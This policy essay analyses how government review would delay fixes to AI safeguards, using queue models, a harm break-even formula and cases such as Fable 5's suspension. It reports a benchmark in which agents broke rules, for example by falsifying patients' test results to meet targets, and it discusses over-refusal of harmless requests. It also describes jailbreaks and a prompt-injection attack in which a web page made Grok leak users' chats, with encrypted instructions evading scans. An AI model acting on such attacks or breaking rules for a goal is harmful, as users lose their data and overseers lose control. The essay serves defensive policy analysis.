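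With one example of each type of attack, retraining the classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. Because attackers adapt, the classifier was also tested on altered versions of each attack that it had not seen, and their success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. When it trained without the imitations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set. Simple text filters that a language model wrote from the same examples also stopped many of the original attacks but were much less effective against the altered ones.

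The experiment measured how few examples a defence needs, not how many hours a company takes to use them. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could recognise a successful attack afterwards, and they did not test attackers who knew how the retraining worked. They add that fast retraining may not be enough if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage, because the first attack succeeds before the company can fix the model.

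Some of the same researchers later worked on making classifiers harder to beat in the first place. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. A first check, which takes little compute, uses the model's internal signals to pick out suspicious exchanges and passes them to a more thorough check. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system and found no method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation, and it used less than a fortieth of the compute of the team's first design of this kind.

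A stronger classifier should mean fewer urgent fixes, but it doesn't shorten the work of fixing a bypass when someone finds one, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards five months later.

Automation can shorten that work. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report on a classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies sells to protect other companies' chatbots. When staff did the work by hand, closing one gap took 40 to 90 hours, spread over a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle only three or four a month. The automated process takes 16 to 24 hours:

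- Staff spend about two hours confirming the problem and collecting at least 30 examples.
- Language models take about five hours to write some 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.
- The system spends about three hours checking these and selecting the ones that the current classifier gets wrong or finds difficult.
- Retraining takes about six hours, and two of the six rounds studied needed a further eight hours of corrective training.

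A new version can go live only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls both when the classifier misses an attack and when it blocks a harmless request. Over the six rounds, the classifier improved on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by a quarter of a point on the sixth. That is reassuring about regressions, at least for a small classifier that handles single exchanges and not long conversations. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 gaps. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to staff. One of the 14 fixes dealt with misinformation about territorial sovereignty, so it was not a safety fix in the sense used here.

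Ming and colleagues write that the pace of safety fixes now depends on how quickly new threats appear and how quickly fixes "clear release review", no longer on engineering. As companies make fixes faster, a review of fixed length takes up a larger share of the exposure window. A 30-day government review is about two-thirds of the window when a fix takes two weeks and nearly all of it when a fix takes a day.

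Defences that update themselves would be even harder to fit into an approval rule. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one that searches the web and research papers for new jailbreaks and regularly adds what it finds to its knowledge base. A reviewer would have no finished version to approve unless the rule covered the updating process. Sangfor still has a person confirm each new threat, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

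### What the changelogs record

It is harder to establish how often companies ship safety fixes. Changelogs, the notes in which companies list what they have changed, give a partial record. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* covers 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice.

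The resulting figure of 61.1% for updates that could raise systemic risk is based on a judgement about kinds of update, not a count of harm. The study did find that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% better on mathematical reasoning than their first releases.

The 4.8% of updates that focused on safety and security were about seven updates in sixteen months, across five large companies. Sangfor alone closed twice as many gaps in two months. Companies probably make many fixes without a changelog entry or include them in larger updates, so the figure shows how rarely a published update is mainly about safety. A regulator that used this figure to estimate how many fixes it would review could end up badly understaffed.

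The Future Society recommends three levels of scrutiny for model updates. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would get a full risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simpler one, or none. Safety improvements "should be encouraged", which leaves unclear whether a company would need approval to ship them.

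Sorting updates into these levels would be difficult when one release contains several kinds of change. OpenAI's faulty update combined changes to user feedback, memory and how current the model's information was, and a company could include a safety fix in a similar bundle. The study acknowledges that a large jump in capability could be misclassified as a lesser change. It suggests clear thresholds based on the type of update, and standard public documentation for every change.

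### Known flaws that stayed open

A company with no regulator to wait for may still be slow to fix a flaw, though critics of review often assume otherwise. xAI learned in June 2026 that a malicious web page could make Grok send a user's chats and other personal information to an attacker. Grok was still leaking data when SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) covered the problem on 20 August, citing Ars Technica. xAI had therefore known about the flaw for at least seven weeks without fixing it, even though no review rule was delaying a fix.

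Part of the reason may be technical. The attack encrypts its instructions, and the researchers who studied it believe safeguards miss them because the scan happens before the model decodes the text. Retraining a classifier on more examples would not solve that. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the technique also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini, so the weakness was not limited to xAI.

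More recently, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that a security researcher alleges Anthropic's chatbots are still vulnerable to jailbreaks he and several collaborators described in July, and that the company doesn't answer emails about them. If he is right, the flaws have been open for about five months, even though Anthropic promised in June to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. This is one person's allegation, and Anthropic may have decided that some of the jailbreaks are too minor to be urgent.

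Nobody knows how typical these cases are. Failures as public as Grok's put much more pressure on a company to act quickly and explain itself than flaws known only to a few researchers. Even when a fix is confirmed, it may not be clear how quickly the company made it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had patched a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode that had exposed users' chat histories, but the patch alone doesn't show how long those users were exposed.

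Companies' published safety policies are a poor guide to how fast they will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Because the commitments are so loose, outsiders can rarely show that a company is late with a fix. Exempting fixes from review would not help users whose provider has not started on one, but a legal deadline for fixes might.

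## How much time government review adds

The delay to a safety fix is the time between the day the company would have released it without the rule and the day the rule allows its release. This can be shorter than the review, because a company that submits a fix while still running its own tests is delayed only by the days the review continues after those tests finish. It can also be much longer, because reviewers have other work and some fixes fail review.

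### The parts of the delay

A company first prepares a file describing the flaw, the change and its own test results. The file then waits until a tester is free to begin testing. If the fix fails, the company revises and resubmits it.

Suppose the file takes P days, each round takes Q days in the queue and T days of testing, and a repair between rounds takes R days. If a fraction f of submissions fails in every round, the average fix needs 1/(1 − f) rounds, which gives:

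average delay = P + (Q + T)/(1 − f) + R × f/(1 − f)

If, to use invented figures, the file takes three days to prepare, the queue ten, testing seven and a repair five, and one test in five ends in failure, the average delay is 25.5 days. Testing makes up only about a third of that, so an agency that reports only its testing time will greatly understate the delay companies face.

Users lose little when review blocks a fix that doesn't work. In estimating the delay from review, a drafter should therefore mainly count the extra rounds that sound fixes go through, for example because a file was incomplete.

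The delay also depends on how many agencies review the model. If several agencies test at the same time, the company waits for the slowest one. If they test in turn, it waits for the total of their testing times. The June executive order divided testing among several national security bodies and did not give CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

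There is little public evidence on how long testing takes. In one example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, according to *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. Publication took another nine days. CAISI may not have started on the day of release, so the testing itself could have taken less time.

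The assessment covered the whole model, including its general abilities, skill at cyberattacks and the strength of its safeguards. A retrained classifier would need far fewer tests, though CAISI has not published a typical time for reviewing one.

The review periods that politicians discuss are a poor guide to how much time review would add to a safety fix. Before the June order, some AI companies wanted a period of about 14 days, while one draft allowed up to 90, The Portland Medium reported. Those numbers came from a negotiation over new models.

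### CAISI's capacity

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million.

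IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

CAISI may get more money. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for it, partly to support rapid testing of frontier systems. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version that runs basic evaluations.

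A larger budget wouldn't shorten the queue immediately. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. If a law made review compulsory as soon as it passed, CAISI would have the extra work before it had the extra staff.

CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That total covers the period since the centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, so it averages between 15 and 20 a year, though the recent rate is probably higher. The Chinese company Sangfor closed 14 gaps in a single classifier in about two months. At that pace, one company would submit more than 80 fixes a year if each needed its own review.

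The total also doesn't show how much work each assessment took. For some, developers gave CAISI unreleased models with reduced safeguards so that it could look for national security risks. In other work, CAISI found ways around Anthropic's safeguards that the company then patched. Review can therefore also lead to a fix by uncovering a flaw that nobody had reported.

Outsiders can check few of these assessments. NIST's list of updates includes only a handful of named models, mostly Chinese ones. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its findings. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office wrote to two White House officials about reports of the same restriction (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out three weeks later, so the restriction was either partial or brief.

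NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the centre has also changed its name. Its agreements with developers are still voluntary. A mandatory system would need published figures on how many submissions it received and how long each spent waiting and in testing. Without them, neither Congress nor a company could tell whether a slow decision came from difficult tests or too few testers.

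### A worked example of a queue

The following figures are illustrative. Imagine one review team that handles one submission at a time and can complete 40 a year, or one about every nine days. The 40 is a round number, not an estimate of CAISI's speed. Submissions arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in years, is:

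average time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

| Submissions a year | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 30 | 37 days |
| 35 | 73 days |
| 38 | 183 days |
| 39 | 365 days |

Going from 30 submissions a year to 38 raises the workload by about a quarter but makes the wait five times as long, because the spare capacity the team uses to clear a backlog falls from ten reviews a year to two. Quiet weeks don't help much, since the team can't review submissions that haven't arrived yet.

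By the same arithmetic, if the team could complete 50 reviews a year, 38 submissions would take an average of 30 days each. Extra staff therefore make the most difference when an office is close to capacity.

Failed tests also use up review capacity. If one submission in five failed each time and went straight back into the queue, 30 new submissions a year would take as long as 38 that all passed, about 183 days on average. This figure excludes the time companies spend on repairs.

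Suppose that two of the 38 submissions are safety fixes, and that the team drops whatever it is doing when one arrives. A fix then waits only for other fixes, so fixes take an average of 1/(40 − 2) of a year, or about 10 days, which cuts their delay by more than 90%. The other 36 submissions take slightly longer, about 192 days on average instead of 183.

Testing takes up nearly all of those 10 days because, in the example, a fix takes as long to test as a new model, nine days on average. If testing a fix took two days, the whole review would take about two days. If the team finished its current case before starting on a fix, the average review time would rise from 10 days to about 18.

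Priority works this well only when few submissions have it. If companies got half of the 38 submissions into the priority queue, those 19 would take about 17 days each and the rest would take nearly a year. Safety fixes were under 5% of the published updates in the Future Society's sample, close to the two in 38 assumed here. But companies would have a strong reason to label more updates as safety fixes if doing so shortened review by months.

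The formula gives a long-run average, and a new office with an empty queue would take many years to reach the 183-day figure. Its managers would hire more people or make reviews less thorough before then. But AI companies often release models close together to keep up with rivals, which makes queues longer than random arrivals would. Some waits would also be far above the average. With 38 submissions and no priority, about one in twenty would wait more than 18 months.

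### Release delays in the EU and UK

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has the largest dataset on past delays. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared EU and UK release dates with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

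Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. These percentages are shares of releases, so they don't show how long users waited. European users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which was then the top-ranked model for capability, but European developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the day of the American launch. British users got every top-ranked model without delay.

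The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Euronews (2026) reported the study as showing that EU data protection rules are stalling AI adoption.

That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. A company's public explanation for a delay is weak evidence of its actual reasons, because blaming a regulator is easier than admitting that a product isn't ready. The researchers describe regulation as the primary cause in those 56 cases, but not necessarily the only one.

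Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but regulation seems to have held back more releases in the EU. The researchers who compared the two markets think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. If the researchers are right, a vague rule can cause delay even when nobody has to wait for approval. For example, a company might hold back a retrained classifier while its lawyers decide whether it counts as a modified model.

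The study provides less evidence about mandatory review. Data protection law doesn't generally require a regulator's approval before a launch, so most of these companies were probably waiting for legal certainty rather than approval. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

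The sample also includes only model releases, so it leaves out most safety fixes. The researchers measured delay relative to the United States, so an American review that held up a launch everywhere would count as no delay.

Delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from Europe, though they gave some models only to selected organisations. After the American government's action against Fable 5 in June, the researchers suggested that US national security concerns might now limit European access more than European regulation does.

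### The suspension of Fable 5

That action is the closest real case to a government review of a safety fix. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and that officials didn't object. By Anthropic's account, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

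Two days after the launch, on a Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about the jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without describing the threat. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

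The government acted about a day after Amazon's call, and reversing the decision took 18 days. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Restoring Mythos 5 first is odd for a safety review because it had fewer safeguards, but its users were a small group the government had approved, while Fable 5 was for everyone.

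The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that CAISI had tested. Neither Anthropic nor the government has disclosed when the classifier was ready or how long CAISI spent testing it, so it is unclear how much of the 19 days offline went to engineering, testing or negotiation.

On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies had already decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree. The classifier was probably finished or nearly finished by then, so getting agreement probably took at least three days. It could have taken much longer, since retraining a classifier can take anywhere from a day to several weeks, and the engineering might have filled most of the 19 days or very few of them.

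The talks also covered more than the fix. In return for the government dropping the licence requirement, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Transformer attributes the original decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, with CAISI only marginally involved. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since early in the year over military use of its models. A fix from a company on better terms with the government might have gone through faster.

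### How far the case applies to a review law

The case was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A review law would normally specify what a company must submit, who decides and on what grounds, but Anthropic had to find out most of this by negotiating.

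A larger difference is that the suspension took Fable 5 offline on the first evening, so nobody could use the jailbreak against it during the 19 days. Under an approval rule that covered updates, the flawed version would normally stay in use until the reviewer approved the repair, so the same delay would add 19 days of exposure.

Users lost the model itself. Developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival products, including cheaper Chinese ones. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that part of the damage is permanent, because customers now know that an American model can disappear overnight and have begun planning for alternatives. Many of those alternatives are open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove. If Kahn is right, an abrupt suspension can push users towards systems that nobody can fix.

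The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Many of the company's foreign-born staff need access for their work, and engineers who can't run a model will have trouble testing a repair to it. Anthropic hasn't published how much time it lost to the ban. Legislators would have no reason to include such a ban in a law on pre-release review, and an emergency order could exempt people working on the fix.

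Other features of the case probably made it quicker than a routine review. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and met virtually with officials every day, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed for a settlement. A small company waiting in a queue to have its retrained classifier reviewed could expect none of this attention.

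### The government's case

Officials blame Anthropic for the severity of the order. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had acted to fix the flaw or pause access when officials first called.

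People close to Anthropic reply that the company never refused to fix anything, reached the White House within 15 minutes and received no details it could act on. The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Fox Business reported that it unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic found that it exposed nothing beyond what weaker models could already do. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

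The government still has a reasonable argument for acting before a full analysis. On the Friday morning, officials had warnings from six companies but no independent measure of the threat. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, waiting would have left a dangerous tool open to anyone. The argument is much weaker for the period after the company had a fix, when every extra day kept the repaired model from its users.

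Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and eventually agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but if it reported their verdict accurately, the technical case for a long suspension was weak.

### False alarms and the severity scale

False alarms from the new classifier made Fable 5 worse at ordinary coding. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false alarms, so outsiders can't weigh it against the 99% of attempts that the classifier blocks.

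Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 with a wider safety margin than any earlier model. Widening the block again was a quick way to deal with the reported jailbreak. A company whose product is offline has a strong reason to accept more false alarms if that will satisfy the government sooner, and a reviewer who tests only for the jailbreak will not notice the increase.

Part of the dispute in June arose because there was no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale from Anthropic and its partners uses capability gain and breadth to measure what an attacker gains, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability to measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

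Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which stay inside the safety margin, from more serious ones. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that every jailbreak reported by then was minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

On the draft scale, the Amazon finding would score low for capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. Its scores on the other criteria are harder to work out from public information. A regulator could use such a scale to decide which fixes to review first, and to set in advance how serious a flaw must be to justify taking a model offline.

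It is hard to decide who should do the scoring. Anthropic and the government reached opposite conclusions from the same report in June, and a shared list of criteria wouldn't by itself have changed that. The company that built the model knows the most about it, but has an interest in a low score when it faces a suspension and a high one when it wants a fix reviewed ahead of others. An independent tester such as CAISI could do the scoring if it had staff available at short notice.

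### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something closer to an ordinary pre-release review. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release to approved partners. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limited preview began on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI scheduled that launch for 9 July.

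The public therefore waited 13 days longer than the first approved partners. The whole review took at least that long, because officials began looking at the model before the Fable 5 order. OpenAI had expected a similar wait, as its chief executive had told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick had written that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If officials don't acknowledge an approval, it has no start date, deadline or record of how long each step took, so its delays are hard to measure or challenge. GPT-5.6 was a new model, so the 13-day delay kept users from getting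 a product but didn't leave them exposed to a flaw that OpenAI had already fixed.

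## When waiting for review does more harm than good

A review that takes two or three weeks may be well worth the wait for one fix and indefensible for another. To judge, a rule-writer has to compare the harm the open flaw causes during the review with the harm the review prevents. Six quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- h, the harm per day from the open flaw
- D, the days that review adds
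- p, the chance that the fix is itself harmful
- s, the share of harmful fixes that review would catch
- L, the daily harm of a bad fix
- T, the days until someone notices the bad fix and reverses it

Waiting costs h × D. Shipping at once risks an average loss of p × L × T, and review would have prevented a share s of that. Shipping first is therefore better when:

h × D > s × p × L × T

Dividing the right-hand side by h gives the break-even point, the number of days at which waiting and shipping do equal harm. Harm can be measured in any unit, as long as h and L use the same one.

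Suppose a flaw causes 100 units of harm a day, and the company retrains a classifier to fix it. Suppose also that one fix in ten is harmful and that review catches half of the harmful ones. A harmful fix blocks too many harmless requests, which causes users 200 units of harm a day until complaints lead the company to undo it after four days. Review then prevents 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 × 4 = 40 units of harm on average. The unfixed flaw causes that much harm in 0.4 days, so any review longer than about ten hours does more harm than good.

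Suppose the company retrains the model's weights instead. A mistake there can affect every answer, so a bad version does 5,000 units of harm a day, and the fault is subtle enough to last 30 days. Review prevents 7,500 units of harm on average, so it does more good than harm if it takes less than 75 days. A 30-day review would prevent 4,500 more units of harm than it caused, whereas for the classifier it would cause 2,960 more than it prevented.

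The formula assumes that the fix works. If one fix in ten leaves the flaw open, each day of waiting does only 90 units of harm on average, and both break-even points rise by about a ninth.

### Reducing the harm during the wait

A company can lower h by taking an interim measure, such as blocking a whole topic, or by withdrawing the product. Users lose something either way, and that loss should be counted with h because it also lasts until the fix ships. The figures below continue the invented example.

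| While the fix waits | Harm from the flaw, per day | Cost to users, per day | Break-even, classifier | Break-even, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interim measure | 100 | 0 | 0.4 days | 75 days |
| Broad block | 10 | 15 | 1.6 days | 300 days |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 500 | 0.08 days | 15 days |

With the broad block in place, review can take longer before the wait does more harm than good, though the limit is still only 1.6 days. Withdrawing the model shortens the limit because users lose the whole product. On these figures, withdrawal makes sense only if the flaw does more than 500 units of harm a day. A government that orders a withdrawal over a less harmful flaw has to review the repair faster than if it had left the model running.

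The average harm to users can hide which users are harmed most. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful prompts. One, Llama-3.1-8B, refused about 16% of the harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A hurried block on hateful content could easily cause similar refusals.

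### How often software fixes go wrong

System administrators face a similar choice whenever a vendor releases a security patch. The risk of a bad patch falls with time, because other people install it and report problems, but the risk of a break-in rises as attackers learn of the flaw and write tools to exploit it. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) advises administrators to install a patch as soon as the expected cost of a break-in reaches the expected cost of a bad patch.

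To estimate the first risk, they checked 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of vulnerabilities, of which 112 had a patch they could assess. Vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of those patches, or about 18%, and three of the revised versions were faulty too. Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce that a patch was bad, and in one case took 500. Shostack, one of the researchers, later wrote on a mailing list that about one patch in six was bad and that most replacements came within about 30 days.

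Beattie and colleagues suggested patching after either 10 or 30 days, when the discovery of new faults slowed down. A regulator can't apply those numbers to pre-release review, because an administrator who waits ten days learns from everyone who didn't wait. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. Pre-release review keeps the fix from all users, so waiting reveals only the faults that the reviewer's own tests can find.

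Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. They searched for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability and inspected a random sample of 50 cases by hand. They estimated that about 5% of security fixes broke something and about 7% didn't completely fix the vulnerability. Both figures are probably too low, because the search missed later repairs that didn't mention the vulnerability. The p of 0.1 in the examples lies between these results and the older 18%.

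The faults also lasted a long time. Developers took a median of 33 days to repair a fix that had broken something, close to the T of 30 in the weights example, and about six months to complete a fix that had left the hole partly open. An incomplete fix can do its own harm because developers may believe the software is now safe, as Woo (2025) points out in a later study of patches.

Li and Paxson found that security fixes were smaller than other fixes, with a median of 7 changed lines against 16. They couldn't establish whether security fixes fail more or less often than others, so the difference in size doesn't show that security fixes are safer.

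In a later economic model, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treat the choice as a trade-off between keeping information secret and keeping systems running. An AI regulator must settle a similar trade-off before using the formula, since h mostly measures misuse and L often measures lost service. Weighing one against the other, such as deciding how many blocked homework questions equal one successful cyberattack, is a political judgement.

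### Regressions from AI safety changes

There seems to be no comparable public count for AI, so any value of p for a safety fix is a guess. Researchers know more about how such fixes go wrong than about how often they do.

The most familiar fault is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Safety training commonly pairs harmful requests with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that the model learns to refuse when it sees certain cues in those requests, including harmless phrases that also appear in ordinary questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small model through safety training and found that its chance of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. A company that cut training short to ship a fix sooner could release a model in that state.

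Safety training can also reduce a model's abilities, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two sets of safety data, in which the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Several remedies reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. Because the loss can affect anyone who uses the model, these results support a much higher L for the weights than for a classifier.

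A model can be safe without over-refusing, however. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, a model called Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. A reviewer can therefore reasonably reject a fix that makes a model refuse far more harmless prompts.

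Whether a reviewer would notice a fault in a fix depends on the tests. *PatchBench* tested four repair methods on four models. Some repairs blocked most harmful variants of a jailbreak but also made the models refuse many harmless prompts that resembled it. The models' scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed. If reviewers ran only the knowledge test, s would be close to zero for this kind of fault. The harmless prompts that exposed it take little time to run.

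Other regressions are harder to find. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers updates that raised average accuracy but broke some answers that had been right. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, predicted on all six benchmarks which answers would break. Businesses that build on a model often discover these faults themselves because, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers rarely disclose what an update has made worse. The T of four days in the classifier example is realistic for a fault that annoys users, as the GPT-4o update did, but too short for a gap in a safeguard, since the people who benefit from the gap won't report it.

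Replacing a whole model is riskier than repairing one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models tasks with a performance target that they could most easily meet by breaking rules, such as by falsifying patients' test results to fill a clinical trial. Newer models broke the rules more often than their predecessors in four product families and less often in five. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the success rate of attacks rose by 8 points between generations of GPT models and by 10 points for Claude, but fell for the two other families tested. Claude remained the least harmful family overall. A new generation differs from the last in far more ways than a repaired model differs from the original, so these results overstate p for a fix, but they are relevant when a company delivers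 its fix as part of a new model.

Some researchers are trying to make review of each update unnecessary. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region T around the model's current weights (a different T from the one above) in which every possible set of weights θ′ satisfies:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures bad performance on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over all inputs, and δ is the highest average allowed. If an update would move the weights outside the region, the method moves them back to a point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so a reviewer could check the region once instead of reviewing each update.

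This would bring p close to zero for the property that φ measures. It gives no protection against faults nobody thought to measure, and it doesn't ensure that the fix works. The guarantee also has a small chance of failing because it is calculated from a limited sample of data. The experiments used image recognition, hate speech detection and adaptation to new languages, which are much simpler tasks than those a general chatbot handles.

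### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best-known harmful security update came from CrowdStrike, which had a slow release route for some changes and a fast one for others. Its security program, Falcon, runs deep inside customers' computers, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both routes. New program code took the slow one, going through automated and manual testing, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

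CrowdStrike used the fast route for configuration files that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. It released 10 to 12 of these a day to protect customers against new attacks within hours. An automated validator checked each file, and the company then sent it to all customers at once.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released code for detecting a new type of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch because they accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the program never had to read it. The first four configuration files for the feature, released in March and April, also accepted any value for that input and worked normally.

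On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, the company released two more configurations, one of which required a specific value for the twenty-first input. The validator was also written on the assumption that there were 21 inputs, so it passed the configuration. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a twenty-first input that didn't exist, went past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

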